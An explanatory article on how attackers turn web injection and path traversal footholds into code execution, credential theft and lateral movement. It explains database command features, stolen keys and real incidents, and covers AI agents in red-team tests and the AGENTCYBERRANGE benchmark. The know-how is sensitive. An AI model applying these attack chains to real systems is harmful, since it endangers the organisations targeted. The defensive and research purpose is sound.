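# From a web injection flaw to code execution, data theft and lateral movement, and how far AI can automate the steps

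## What does an attacker hold after a first break-in through a web application?

A web application is a program that people use through a browser, such as a bank's customer portal, an online shop or a company's internal chat tool. Anyone who can reach it over the internet can send it input that its developers never expected, and many intrusions begin that way. MITRE, an American research non-profit, catalogues attackers' techniques, and its *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) lists dozens of criminal and state-backed groups that broke into networks through a website or other internet-facing system.

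After a first break-in through a web application, an attacker usually has only a limited ability, such as altering one database query or reading a file. This is called a foothold. Post-exploitation is everything that comes after it, when the attacker tries to turn the foothold into control of the machine, stolen data or access to other machines. Attackers were already gaining footholds in bulk in 2008, when, according to MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in its list of software weaknesses, they compromised a large number of web servers with one attack string that worked unchanged against many different programs. The later steps are harder to automate because they depend much more on the particular target. The evidence below concerns whether AI systems can now carry them out.

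### What sits behind a web page

A browser requests a page from a web server, which accepts connections from the internet. The server passes the request to the application code, which the site's developers wrote. Most pages need stored data, such as prices, orders or messages, so the code sends a query to a database, often in a language called SQL. The code puts the results into a page, and the web server returns the page to the browser.

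Each of these programs runs under an operating-system account and can do only what that account's privileges allow. A careful administrator gives the web server an account that can open the site's own files and little else. The database program runs under its own operating-system account, while the application logs in to the database with a separate name and password. That login has its own rights, such as permission to read the orders table but not to delete it.

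The internal network includes other databases, file servers, staff computers and the machines administrators use to manage the rest. A firewall normally blocks traffic from the internet to these systems. But the web server often needs a route to some of them to do its job, and an attacker who controls the server can use the same route. MITRE warns that in cloud hosting, a compromised application may also open a path to the interfaces the customer uses to manage its rented machines.

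### How data comes to act as instructions

MITRE keeps three catalogues that security researchers use as a common vocabulary. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake in software and hardware. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced in October, has 956 of them. CAPEC describes patterns of attack on such mistakes. ATT&CK records what real intruders do, grouped by goal. It calls these goals tactics, and the current edition has 15 for enterprise networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

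Injection is one of the broadest weaknesses in the CWE. MITRE's *CWE-74* defines it as building a command partly from outside input and passing it to another component without neutralising the characters that change how that component interprets it. The component receives the command and the input as a single piece of text, in which only punctuation and keywords separate the developer's part from the visitor's. Because visitors can also type punctuation and keywords, their input can change the command.

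SQL injection inserts an attacker's input into a database query as SQL. MITRE's example is a page that lists a user's items. The query asks for items that belong to the logged-in user and match the name typed into a search box. An attacker types a name followed by a condition that is always true. The database reads the condition as part of the query, which no longer filters by owner, and the page lists everybody's items. The standard remedy is to send the command and the values separately, so that the database never parses a value as SQL.

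Path traversal attacks manipulate file names. MITRE's *CWE-22* describes a social network that stores each member's profile as a file in one folder and finds the right file by adding the requested user name to the folder's name. An attacker instead sends the notation for "go up a folder" several times, followed by the name of another file, and the site displays that file. MITRE classes this separately from injection, as a name that resolves to the wrong thing, but it closely resembles injection because the developer expected a plain label and the operating system interpreted it as a path. One remedy is to have visitors pick from a fixed list of numbered files, so that they never supply a name.

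Template injection targets the software that assembles pages and emails. A template is text with placeholders that a template engine on the server fills in. Many engines also evaluate small expressions, for example to add up a basket or format a date. Suppose a shop lets customers write their own gift message. The engine only prints the message if the code passes it in as a value. But if the code pastes the message into the template before the engine runs, the engine evaluates any expression in it. A customer who writes a sum in the engine's notation then receives a card with the answer. The sum is harmless, but it shows that the server is computing what the customer wrote. MITRE's *CWE-1336* recommends engines with a restricted mode that limits what an expression can do.

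None of this is exotic. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second and path traversal sixth.

### Four abilities

MITRE's *Enumeration of Technical Impacts* sorts what an attacker can gain from any weakness into eight kinds. Two of them are ways of making a system slow or unreliable, and two more concern getting past protections and hiding one's activity. The remaining four matter most for what follows a foothold:

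- reading data;
- writing data, which includes changing and deleting it;
- running code, or code execution: making the target machine carry out instructions of the attacker's choice;
- acting as someone else, so that a system grants the attacker another person's or program's rights.

The value of each ability also depends greatly on how much of the system it reaches. MITRE separates effects on one application from effects on the whole machine, the network, or a critical piece of the organisation's infrastructure. For example, an attacker who can read data may be limited to what the application's database login can access, or may be able to read every file on the server.

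What each flaw typically gives at the outset looks roughly like this:

| Flaw | Reading data | Writing data | Running code | Acting as someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Yes, within the rights of the application's database login | Often, if that login may write | Seldom at first | Sometimes, if the flawed query is the one that checks passwords |
| Path traversal | Yes, any file the application's account may open | Only if the flawed feature saves files | Not at first | Not at first |
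| Template injection | Usually, whatever values the template can reach | Depends on the engine | Often, unless the engine restricts expressions | Only as the application itself |

The table involves some judgement, because the CWE entries record what can happen but rarely how often. MITRE lists all four abilities as possible consequences of SQL injection, but code execution is indirect, typically through a file that the database writes and the server later runs. MITRE rates *CAPEC-108*, the attack pattern that leads from SQL injection to system commands, "low" in likelihood and "very high" in severity. Path traversal can also lead to code execution if the attacker can overwrite a program file. For template injection, MITRE lists only code execution as a consequence. This is slightly too narrow, because one of MITRE's own examples is a product where the flaw let an attacker read the user name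 and password for the database.

### Credentials, privileges and chains

That example shows how an attacker who can read data can go on to act as someone else without exploiting another software flaw. A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that proves identity to a system. Applications need their own credentials to log in to databases and other services, and they have to store them somewhere. An attacker who reads one can present it, and the receiving system has no ready way to tell the attacker from the owner.

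Two more terms from ATT&CK describe what an attacker does next. Privilege escalation means gaining higher permissions. MITRE notes that intruders can often enter and look around with an ordinary account but need higher permissions to reach their objectives. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives examples ranging from the root account, which has full control of a machine, to a user account with access to one particular system. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation. MITRE says intruders do this by exploiting flaws in internal services or by using legitimate credentials and the network's own administration tools, which may be stealthier.

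A chain is a sequence of such steps in which each depends on what an earlier one produced. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University test of AI systems' attacking skills, describes one. The attacker finds an unadvertised page that passes its input to the operating system as a command, and uses it to run code on the web server. The attacker then escalates to root, moves to an application server and a database server, and takes control of the whole cluster of machines.

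Every step in an attack chain has preconditions, facts about the target that must hold for the step to work. A stolen database password is useless if the database accepts connections only from a machine the attacker cannot use, or if an administrator has since changed the password. The attacker seldom knows such facts beforehand and needs environment-specific reasoning, which means finding them out for this particular target and choosing the next step accordingly. MITRE rates the skill needed to get from SQL injection to system commands as high because the attacker most likely has to know how the system works inside, and without that knowledge gets few signs of whether the attack is succeeding. MITRE first published that entry in 2014, with human attackers in mind, but it still fairly describes how the later steps differ from the mass compromise of 2008, which required no knowledge of individual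 victims.

### When the foothold is already enough

If the first flaw reaches the data the attacker came for, the attacker does not need to escalate further along the chain.

In early 2026, the security firm CodeWall pointed an AI agent at Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop, issuing a command or web request, reading the result and choosing its next action. A person usually sets the goal but doesn't have to approve each step. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, CodeWall's agent started with no credentials and had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. It got in through a single SQL injection flaw. Lilli's code handled the values in each request safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into the query, a mistake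 that conventional scanners had missed.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, all readable, on topics such as strategy and mergers. In these accounts, the database login already had the necessary rights, so the agent did not need to take over the server or move to another machine to reach them.

It is less clear how much data CodeWall took. McKinsey said that it fixed the problems within hours and that outside investigators found no evidence that the researcher, or anyone else without authorisation, had accessed client data. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, reports that reply and notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used, which limits what outsiders can confirm. The two accounts are compatible if the agent could have read the messages but mostly did not. Either way,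 the case offers little evidence about chaining, but it shows that an agent can do serious harm without getting beyond its foothold.

### What the evidence has to settle

Two more terms, harness and cyber range, come up in nearly every test of AI attackers. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a plan. The same model can do much better or worse depending on its harness, so researchers usually name both when they report results, as in "GPT-5.5 with Codex", where GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's model and Codex is the harness. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attack and defence, with working machines, accounts and flaws. Researchers can watch an agent try a whole intrusion there without harming anyone, then reset the network for the next attempt.

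We need evidence on whether automation stops after the foothold and, if so, why. It might be expected to stop there because the later steps seem harder to automate. Finding a known type of flaw is largely pattern recognition, and MITRE lists tools that automated SQL injection without AI. The later steps require reasoning about the specific environment, over a long sequence in which one wrong guess can waste all the earlier work.

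The first results do not fit that argument very well. Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and on 8 simulated company networks with a total of 156 internal machines. GPT-5.5 with Codex did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks, so on this test breaking in was, if anything, harder than post-exploitation. With more concrete hints it solved 33.0% and 46.3%, which suggests that part of the difficulty in both was finding what there was to attack.

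I would not lean on the comparison between the two halves, though.

No common scale of difficulty connects the web tasks, which gave the agents only a site's address, with the post-exploitation tasks, which gave them an entry point into a network. Liu and colleagues also saw agents fail multi-step chains once inside, as the simple argument predicts, but they ran their tests in the first half of 2026 and newer models have come out since. A success rate alone also doesn't show why an agent failed. It may stop because it cannot work out the next step, because its harness has lost a password it found an hour earlier, or because the network's defences block every way forward. Each cause would lead to a different forecast of what better models will do.

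## When does SQL injection give control of the server?

SQL injection gives an attacker only the application's database login, so controlling the whole server requires a way to run code outside the database. The attacker can have the database write a file that another program later runs, or use a database feature that starts operating-system commands. The attacker can also take over the application first, by reading or changing its records, such as its list of administrators, and then logging in.

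A server closed to one of these routes may be open to another. Which routes are open depends mostly on the database product and its version, the rights of the application's login, any changes to the default settings, whether the database shares a machine with the web server, and where the database process is allowed to write.

### Writing a file that another program runs

Databases can import and export files, so that an administrator can load a price list or save a report. An attacker who reaches the export feature through an injected query can choose what the file contains. The file does nothing until a program runs it. That program is usually the web server, because many web servers run any script in the site's folder. A script planted there to run commands the attacker sends in web requests is called a web shell.

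For this to work, all of the following have to hold:

- the database login has the right to write files;
- the database's settings allow writing to a useful folder;
- the operating system lets the database process write there;
- the program that will run the file is on the same machine, or shares the folder over the network;
- the attacker knows or can guess where the folder is.

In MySQL, a widely used open-source database, the right to write files is called the FILE privilege. MySQL's reference manual advises administrators not to give it to ordinary users, because anyone who has it can write wherever the database process can. Developers often give an application "all privileges" on its own database, but this doesn't include FILE. In his reply to a bug report by Ingham (2003), *load_file privileges not working as documented*, Paul DuBois of MySQL explained that FILE exists only at the level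 of the whole server, so an administrator has to grant it separately.

The secure_file_priv setting can also restrict a login with FILE. According to the MySQL manual, an administrator can leave it empty to impose no limit, name one folder for all imports and exports, or set it to NULL to turn them off. MySQL's *WL#6782*, a design note for version 5.7, describes the older default, which let a user with FILE create files anywhere the server had permission to write. The developers changed it so that the standard Linux packages confine imports and exports to a dedicated folder, from which web servers don't normally run scripts. The database reads the setting only at startup, so an attacker can't loosen it with an injected query.

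MySQL's export feature never overwrites an existing file, so an attacker can't use it to replace one of the site's own pages and has to find a place where a new file will work. The database itself can run the file, because MySQL loads add-ons from a plugin folder. Its manual warns that if the server can write to that folder, a user may be able to put executable code there. Administrators can prevent this by making the folder read-only for the server or by confining exports to a different folder.

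### Starting a program from inside the database

Some databases can run operating-system commands directly. Administrators use this feature for jobs such as compressing an export or copying a backup to another machine. An attacker who uses it needs a highly privileged database login, but not a web folder or a second program, so this route avoids most of the uncertainty of the file route.

PostgreSQL, another open-source database, has had such a feature, COPY PROGRAM, since version 9.3. In 2019 someone registered it as a vulnerability with a CVE number, the public identifier for a particular flaw. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2019-9193* (2019) rejects that classification. Only superusers, who have every right in the database, and members of one special role can use the feature, and the developers never intended a security boundary between a superuser and the operating-system account that runs the database.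 PostgreSQL won't run as root for the same reason.

The statement correctly adds that two related roles, for reading and for writing files on the server, do not allow their members to use COPY PROGRAM. However, PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* documentation page warns that all three roles bypass the database's own permission checks on files and could lead to superuser-level access. An application login with the file-writing role is therefore much closer to code execution than the role's name suggests.

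PostgreSQL's developers have since argued about whether administrators should be able to remove the feature. Chavez (2025), in *Support a`--with-copy-program` compile flag*, suggested letting people build the database without it. The developer Heikki Linnakangas replied that a superuser has many other ways to reach the operating system. A few weeks later Remizov, in *[PATCH] Add enable_copy_program GUC to control COPY PROGRAM*, proposed a switch that would turn the feature off even for superusers and could be changed only with a restart. Another developer, Ashutosh Bapat, asked what this would add, since administrators can choose not to grant the role.

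Remizov conceded that the switch would not stop a determined superuser, but argued that it would help against automated attacks. Botnets and malware campaigns try COPY PROGRAM first because it takes one statement and needs no preparation, and opportunistic attackers often give up when their standard attack fails. In the incident behind the proposal, the attacker had become superuser through weak or default passwords on an exposed database, without SQL injection. This is one developer's account without figures, but it suggests that even a small difference in configuration defeats many scripts. It is much less clear whether it would defeat an AI agent, which can read the error message and try another method.

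In Microsoft SQL Server the equivalent feature is xp_cmdshell. It is off by default because, according to Microsoft's *xp_cmdshell (Transact-SQL)*, malicious users sometimes try to use it to gain higher privileges. Once an administrator has switched it on, users with the CONTROL SERVER permission, which amounts to full control of the database server, can run commands under the Windows account of the database service. Microsoft notes that this account often has more permissions than the commands need. Users without CONTROL SERVER can run commands only if an administrator has set up a separate, weaker Windows account for them.

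Microsoft's *xp_cmdshell (server configuration option)* recommends leaving the feature off and not using it in new code, but says some older applications need it. An administrator can turn xp_cmdshell on from inside the database, but can't change MySQL's file setting that way. Having xp_cmdshell off by default therefore does little to protect a site whose application logs in as an administrator, because an attacker who injects SQL can turn it on.

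### Changing the application's own records

Most web applications store users, roles and settings in the same database as their other data, and many store sessions there too. A session records that a visitor has logged in, and the visitor's browser identifies the session by sending a long random token with each request. An attacker who can read a logged-in administrator's token can send it too, and the application will treat the attacker as that administrator. An attacker who can write to the database may be able to add an administrator account or give an existing account administrator rights.

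In many applications, an attacker with administrator access can run code on the web server by installing an extension, editing a page template or choosing which external program handles a task. If the application has no such feature, administrator access gives control of only the application, which may be enough for the attacker's purposes.

Most of the preconditions depend on the application. Its database login must be able to read or change the relevant tables, which it usually can because the application needs to do so itself. Session tokens must be stored in the database in a usable form. If the application stores only a hash of each token, which can't practically be reversed, an attacker who reads the hash can't use it to take over the session. Hashed passwords can't be used directly either, although attackers can guess weak ones and compare the hashes. To change data, the attacker also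 needs a flaw that allows writing. Many injection flaws are in queries that only fetch data, and whether the attacker can add a second statement depends on the database and the software that connects the application to it. The attacker must also be able to reach the administrators' pages.

An administrator account added to the database works just as well whether the database runs on the same machine as the web application or on a different one.

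Attackers can also exploit database records that have nothing to do with user accounts. MITRE describes attacks in which the attacker stores a value through SQL injection and another program later puts it into an operating-system command. Its example is an old version of Cacti, a program that graphs network activity. Cacti used query results from its database to start programs, so an attacker who controlled the results controlled what it ran. The attack required no special database rights, but it relied on Cacti using query results this way, which an attacker would learn only by studying the program.

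### Default settings compared

The table sets out how the three products stand by default, according to their makers' documentation.

| | MySQL | PostgreSQL | Microsoft SQL Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write files on the server | Accounts with the FILE privilege | Superusers and members of the file-writing role | Users of xp_cmdshell, among others |
| Where they can write by default | One dedicated folder in standard Linux packages; anywhere the process can write in "standalone" builds | Anywhere the database process can write | Through xp_cmdshell, nowhere until an administrator enables it; then wherever its Windows account can write |
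| What closes the file route | Withholding FILE; setting secure_file_priv to NULL | Withholding superuser rights and the file and program roles | Leaving xp_cmdshell off, for writing by that means |
| Who can start programs | No built-in command; a writable plugin folder can let users add code | Superusers and members of the program-running role | Nobody through xp_cmdshell until an administrator enables it; then CONTROL SERVER or a configured weaker account |
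| What closes the command route | A plugin folder the server cannot write to | Withholding superuser rights and the file and program roles | Leaving xp_cmdshell off and withholding administrator rights |
| Account that programs or files run under | The account of whichever program loads the file | The database's operating-system account, never root | The service's Windows account, or a weaker one |
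| What protects the application's records | The login's rights on each table | The login's rights on each table | The login's rights on each table |

The three products have different safeguards. PostgreSQL relies almost entirely on roles, and nothing further restricts a superuser. MySQL also restricts file locations, even for its own administrators, unless the attacker can restart the server with new settings. SQL Server has a setting that its administrators can change. In all three, an ordinary application login on a current version with default settings has no direct way to write a file or start a program on the server.

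No server-wide setting blocks the attack in the last row. Administrators can revoke a database login's right to change the users table, but then the application can't use that login to register new users.

### MOVEit Transfer: one chain for every customer

Companies use MOVEit Transfer, made by Progress Software, to exchange large or confidential files with outsiders. On 27 May 2023 the criminal group CL0P began exploiting an SQL injection flaw in it that Progress did not yet know about. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory written with the FBI, reports that the attackers then installed a web shell made specifically for MOVEit. The web shell could list the database's contents, download files, collect the keys to customers' Azure cloud storage and create a new administrator account.

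The MOVEit web shell required a second flaw in addition to SQL injection, and that flaw was in MOVEit's own code. *Security Advisory 2023-033* (2023), from CERT-EU, the computer security team for the EU's institutions, identifies it as unsafe deserialisation. Deserialisation turns stored data back into the objects a program works with, and if the data comes from an attacker, the program can end up running the attacker's code.

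Database settings mattered less as a result. MOVEit works with MySQL, SQL Server and Microsoft's cloud service Azure SQL, and CERT-EU notes that what an attacker could learn or alter through the injection itself depended on which one a customer used. But every customer on an affected version had the same flawed program, so CL0P could work out the chain once and repeat it. This is an exception to the idea that later steps require fresh reasoning about each target, because organisations that install the same product have much of their environment in common.

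CL0P also needed little lateral movement, because the files it wanted were in the system it had broken into, or in cloud storage whose keys that system held. *Hackers using MOVEit flaw to deploy web shells, steal data* (2023) quotes a report that in some cases the attackers took data within minutes of installing the web shell. In its earlier campaign against GoAnywhere, another file-transfer product, the group claimed to have stolen data affecting about 130 victims in ten days, and CISA reports that investigators identified no lateral movement from GoAnywhere into the victims' networks. The same CISA advisory lists attempts at lateral movement among CL0P's techniques, so the group probably chose to limit its lateral movement here.

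CL0P could also have used its administrator accounts to log in again if a victim rebuilt the web server but kept the old database, which held those accounts.

### CVE-2025-1094 and the BeyondTrust intrusions

In February 2025 the PostgreSQL project fixed CVE-2025-1094, a flaw in the functions that programs use to make text safe before putting it into a query. If the text had malformed character encoding, these functions could let through punctuation that the database tools then treated as part of a command. A program could therefore have an injection flaw even if its developers had cleaned the input as instructed.

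The main precondition was that the application passed the cleaned text to psql, PostgreSQL's interactive command-line program. This is unusual, because administrators normally type into psql by hand. It has its own command for starting operating-system programs, which run on the same machine as psql and under the account that started it. Restricting the database login's rights therefore gives no protection against this step, and none of the PostgreSQL settings in the table would have helped.

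BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control other people's computers remotely. In December 2024 it disclosed a critical flaw in that software, CVE-2024-12356, while investigating intrusions into customers' systems, including the US Treasury's. The security firm Rapid7 discovered the PostgreSQL flaw while studying the BeyondTrust one, and reported that code execution through the BeyondTrust flaw required the PostgreSQL flaw in every scenario it tested. BeyondTrust's product met the precondition because it passed input to psql.

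The public record doesn't establish that a PostgreSQL bug let intruders into the Treasury. BeyondTrust traced the start of the intrusion to a flaw in a third-party application, which gave the attackers access to one of BeyondTrust's cloud accounts and then to a key for its remote-support service. The Treasury also said that the intruders had used a stolen key. Rapid7 showed what an attacker would need to exploit the product, but not what these attackers did at each step.

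### FortiWeb: a database inside a security appliance

Fortinet's FortiWeb is a web application firewall, which filters out malicious requests, including attempts at SQL injection, before they reach a website. In July 2025 Fortinet disclosed that FortiWeb had an SQL injection flaw, CVE-2025-25257. Anyone who could reach FortiWeb's management interface could exploit the flaw without logging in. Fortinet warned that attackers might run unauthorised code or commands, released fixed versions and advised customers who could not update to turn off the web management interface. Within two weeks CISA had added CVE-2025-25257 to its list of flaws that attackers were already using.

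An attacker could get from the query to code execution by writing a file through the database. FortiWeb is an appliance, a single physical or virtual machine, so the database and the management interface ran on the same machine. The database could also write to a location from which another program loaded code. Running the database and the interface on separate machines, or restricting where the database could write, would have broken this chain. Customers could not easily have done either, because Fortinet controls the appliance's internal setup.

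### Does SQL injection mean server compromise?

Nobody seems to have measured what proportion of SQL injection flaws lead to code execution. MITRE rates the likelihood of reaching system commands as "low", but gives no counts to support the rating. Security advisories and news reports, by contrast, often treat SQL injection as if it gave attackers control of the server, and in MOVEit and FortiWeb it more or less did. But both are packaged products that came to public attention because attackers could exploit them so fully, so they are a poor sample of SQL injection flaws in general.

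SQL injection doesn't always give control of the server. Suppose a shop runs MySQL 8.4, installed from a standard Linux package on its own machine, and the application's login has full rights over the shop's database but no others. An attacker who finds an injection flaw in the search page can't use it to write files, because the login lacks the FILE privilege. Even with FILE, the default setting would only allow writing to a folder that no web server uses, and the web server is on another machine. The attacker could still execute code by getting into the shop's administration pages and finding a feature there that runs it, but otherwise the attack is limited to the database.

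The same flaw in the search page would probably give the attacker control of the server if the developer had put everything on one old server, with a version of MySQL from before the change in 5.7, and had let the application log in as the database administrator. The database process would also need permission to write to the site's folder. A scanner that examined only the search page would produce the same result for both shops.

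SQL injection is even less likely to give an attacker control of the server when the database is a managed cloud service. The provider runs the machine, keeps the operating-system account to itself and usually withholds full superuser rights. The database is also separate from the customer's web server, so an attacker who writes a file on the database machine can't use it on the web server. Microsoft's documentation for xp_cmdshell lists SQL Server as the product it applies to and does not mention Azure SQL. A company that rents a cloud machine and installs SQL Server itself gets none of this protection, though people may call both arrangements "a database in the cloud".

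These measures do little to protect the data in the database. Tenable's *Ensure the 'secure_file_priv' is Configured Correctly* recommends restricting MySQL's file features so that attackers can read fewer sensitive files through SQL injection. That protects files on the server's disk but not the tables, which the login must be able to read for the application to work. The first shop's attacker can copy every order and address in the database without running a command on any of its machines, as CodeWall's agent could have copied McKinsey's chat messages. If a table also holds passwords or keys for other services, the attacker can try those elsewhere.

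## How does reading a single file lead to stolen passwords and keys?

A flaw that only reads files can do as much harm as one that runs code, because web applications keep passwords and keys in files. An application that uses a database needs the database password each time it starts, and nobody is there to type it in, so an administrator usually puts it in a configuration file that the application's operating-system account can read. A path traversal flaw lets an attacker make the application open files under that same account, so file permissions can't protect the secrets the application uses.

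Encrypting the configuration file often doesn't help much, because the application needs a key to decrypt it. Unless a separate service or device holds that key, the attacker can probably read it too.

### What each kind of secret allows

An attacker who reads a password in plain text can use it immediately if they can reach the login page or database and it requires only a password. People also reuse passwords, so one from a forgotten test system sometimes works on a more important system.

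An attacker who reads only a password hash has to crack it by guessing. The attacker does this on their own computers, where the target's administrators can't see or limit the guesses. At 10,000 guesses a second, trying ten million common passwords takes about 17 minutes, while trying every possible password of 12 random characters would take more than a trillion years. The value of a stolen hash therefore depends mostly on how its owner chose the password. Windows networks are a partial exception, because some of their login methods accept the hash itself in place of the password.

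A signing key is often more useful to an attacker than any single password. Many applications track logins by giving each browser a signed record that names the user, instead of keeping their own list of who has logged in. The signature is computed from the record and a secret key. When the browser sends the record back, the application recomputes the signature and accepts the record if the two signatures match. Anyone who has the key can therefore sign a record that names an administrator, and the application will accept it without requiring the administrator's password or a second login step such as a code sent to a phone.

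Private keys give access to other machines. Administrators often log in to servers with a key pair. The server stores the public key and lets in anyone who can prove they hold the private key. A passphrase can protect the private key, but keys for automated jobs seldom have one because nobody is there to type it.

| Secret | What the holder can do | What else has to hold | What makes it useless |
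|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text password | Log in as its owner | The service is within reach and needs no second proof | Changing it everywhere its owner used it |
| Password hash | Guess the password offline | The password is weak enough to guess | Changing the password |
| Session token | Act as a user who has already logged in | The session is still open | Ending the session |
| Signing key | Forge sessions, or other data the application trusts | The holder knows the format and, for a session, a real account | Replacing the key, which also logs out genuine users |
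| Private login key | Log in to machines that accept it | The holder can find and reach those machines | Removing the matching public key from each machine |
| Cloud or online-service key | Use the service with the rights attached to the key | The rights cover something of value | Cancelling the key with the provider |

### Which file, and where it is

Most path traversal flaws don't let an attacker list a folder's contents, so the attacker has to request each file by name. This is easy if the file has a standard name and location. Linux systems keep their list of accounts in the same place, and a packaged product usually has its configuration file in the same folder on every default installation. An attacker who has a copy of the product can look up that location in advance.

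Other locations depend on the organisation. Its developers may have written the application themselves, or an administrator may have moved the files, left a backup in an odd folder or created a private key under a staff member's name. The attacker then has to work out the name, sometimes from another file. For example, a configuration file may contain the location of the logs, and the logs may refer to a backup.

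An attack on n8n depends on some facts that are the same on every installation and others that are specific to the server. n8n lets companies link their other software into automated workflows, for example to copy each new order into a spreadsheet. In January 2026 researchers at the security firm Cyera described a flaw, CVE-2026-21858, that allowed a stranger to read files from the server. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes N8n Instances to Takeover Attacks* explains how Cyera's Dor Attias extended the attack beyond reading files. Without a password, an attacker can read n8n's database and configuration file, use their contents to forge an administrator's session, log in, and create a workflow that runs commands.

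The two files are standard in n8n, but the attacker also needs a workflow with a web form that outsiders can reach. In a notice reproduced in GitLab's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026), n8n warns that further compromise depends on how a customer has deployed the product and uses workflows. Arctic Wolf's *Critical Unauthenticated File Access Vulnerability in n8n* lists database credentials and keys for online services among the data at risk. Which keys are exposed depends on the services the customer has linked.

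Attackers can also combine file reading with flaws that normally only logged-in users can exploit. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) warned of public attack code that used CVE-2026-21858 to extract sensitive data and then ran commands through a second flaw, CVE-2025-68613, which normally requires a login. Even if every user was a trusted colleague, an administrator could not safely put off fixing the second flaw, because an outsider could exploit it by using the first.

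Sometimes the flaw limits how much of a file the attacker can see. Jenkins, a server that builds and tests software automatically, had a flaw that let users with a certain read permission read whole files. According to Security Affairs' *Watch out, experts warn of a critical flaw in Jenkins*, attackers without that permission could read only the first few lines, and the Jenkins team had found ways to read three. That is enough to expose a short file containing only a password, though three lines of a long configuration file may contain nothing useful. The Jenkins team also warned that attackers could read some of the server's cryptographic keys, with limitations, and use them to reach code execution in several ways, including by forging the "remember me" cookie that keeps a user logged in.

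### Pulse Secure: plain-text passwords

A virtual private network (VPN) lets staff connect to their employer's internal network from elsewhere. Many companies run theirs on an internet-facing appliance that checks each person's password. In April 2019 Pulse Secure, a maker of these appliances, released a patch for CVE-2019-11510, a path traversal flaw that let anyone read files from the appliance without logging in. CISA's *Continued Exploitation of Pulse Secure VPN Vulnerability* reports that attackers were still exploiting the flaw widely at the start of 2020.

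Attackers could still use stolen passwords after an organisation had installed the patch. CISA investigated break-ins at US government bodies and companies, and *Continued Threat Actor Exploitation Post Pulse Secure VPN Patching* describes incidents where attackers did this months later. The passwords were for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts across an organisation's network, so they worked on far more than the VPN. Attackers used them to move to other machines, copy files and install ransomware.

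To find out what the flaw exposed, CISA built a small test network with one VPN appliance, one Active Directory server and three accounts whose passwords the testers knew. The testers recovered all three passwords in plain text, including those of the appliance's administrator and the domain administrator, who controls every account in Active Directory. They had entered the domain administrator's password only once, to connect the appliance to the network, and had set the appliance not to save it.

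The third password belonged to an ordinary user, and the testers got it after that user had opened a work computer through the appliance's browser-based remote desktop. The passwords an attacker could find therefore probably depend on which of the appliance's features an organisation's staff have used.

CISA found that conventional antivirus and monitoring software missed the attackers because they logged in with legitimate credentials and used ordinary remote-access services. They also connected from different internet addresses than those used in the original exploitation, so blocking the original addresses would not have stopped the logins.

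A working password didn't guarantee success. In one case, CISA saw an attacker try to sell stolen credentials after failing 30 times to connect to the victim's network, where they had planned to raise their privileges and plant ransomware. CISA doesn't explain the failures. Its alert shows that attackers repeatedly re-entered organisations' networks after patching, but gives no count to show how common this was.

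### Check Point: hashes and old accounts

Check Point sells security gateways, which filter an organisation's internet traffic and often provide its VPN. In May 2024 it disclosed a flaw in them, CVE-2024-24919. Check Point's *Important security update* (2024) says the flaw potentially let an attacker read "certain information" on gateways with remote access turned on. It adds that the attempts seen by then focused on old local accounts protected only by a password. A local account exists on the gateway, separately from the organisation's main directory.

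The security firm mnemonic thought this understated the problem. Cybersecurity Dive reported that mnemonic's researchers found attackers could extract the password hashes of every local account, including any account the gateway used to connect to Active Directory. The attackers still had to crack the hashes, which would have been very difficult if the passwords were long and random.

Help Net Security's *Check Point VPN zero-day exploited since beginning of April (CVE-2024-24919)* quotes mnemonic's observation that some attackers took the main Active Directory database within two to three hours of logging in with a local account. That database holds the password hashes of everyone on the network. Check Point later traced the first attempts to 7 April, seven weeks before the fix, so a customer who installed the fix on the day it came out might already have lost credentials.

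One gateway can hold many passwords and keys. Check Point's list of what to replace after the fix includes the password the gateway uses to query the user directory, the passwords of local VPN users and of the gateway's own operating-system accounts, and several keys and certificates. Some of the certificates belong to a feature that decrypts staff web traffic to check it for malware. Staff computers have to trust the gateway's certificate for this to work, so a thief who had the matching private key and could intercept their connections might be able to pose as almost any website.

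In the discussion below Check Point's notice, a customer asked whether they could skip the fix and just give the VPN accounts stronger passwords. A company representative replied that attackers could steal the new passwords too, so customers should install the fix first and then change the passwords. The fix did not protect the few customers who had turned on a performance feature called CCCD, and their gateways remained vulnerable until they turned it off.

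### Apache: one flaw, three outcomes

A flaw that lets attackers read files can also let them run files, without a stolen password or key. Version 2.4.49 of Apache HTTP Server, one of the most widely used web servers, had a mistake in the code that tidies up the file path in a web address. Attackers could use it to request files outside the site's folders. The announcement of the flaw, *Path traversal and file disclosure vulnerability in Apache HTTP Server 2.4.49* (Eissing, 2021), described the disclosure of files, including the source code of scripts, but did not mention code execution.

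Within a day or two it was clear that some servers were in much greater danger, because attackers could run code on them. CERT-EU's *Vulnerabilities in Apache HTTP Server* (2021) gives two conditions for this. The server must lack a rule that refuses requests for files outside the site's folders, and it must have a module called mod_cgi turned on. CGI is an old method of building web pages in which the server runs a program and returns its output. If the server treats the requested path as a CGI path, it runs the file there. Every server already has many programs on its disk, including the one that carries out typed commands.

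Three servers with the same flawed version could therefore have three different outcomes. A server with the refusal rule in place, which is the usual default, would reject the request. A server without the rule would return the file. If it also had CGI turned on for that path, an attacker could run commands. An attacker could not tell from the version number whether CGI was on.

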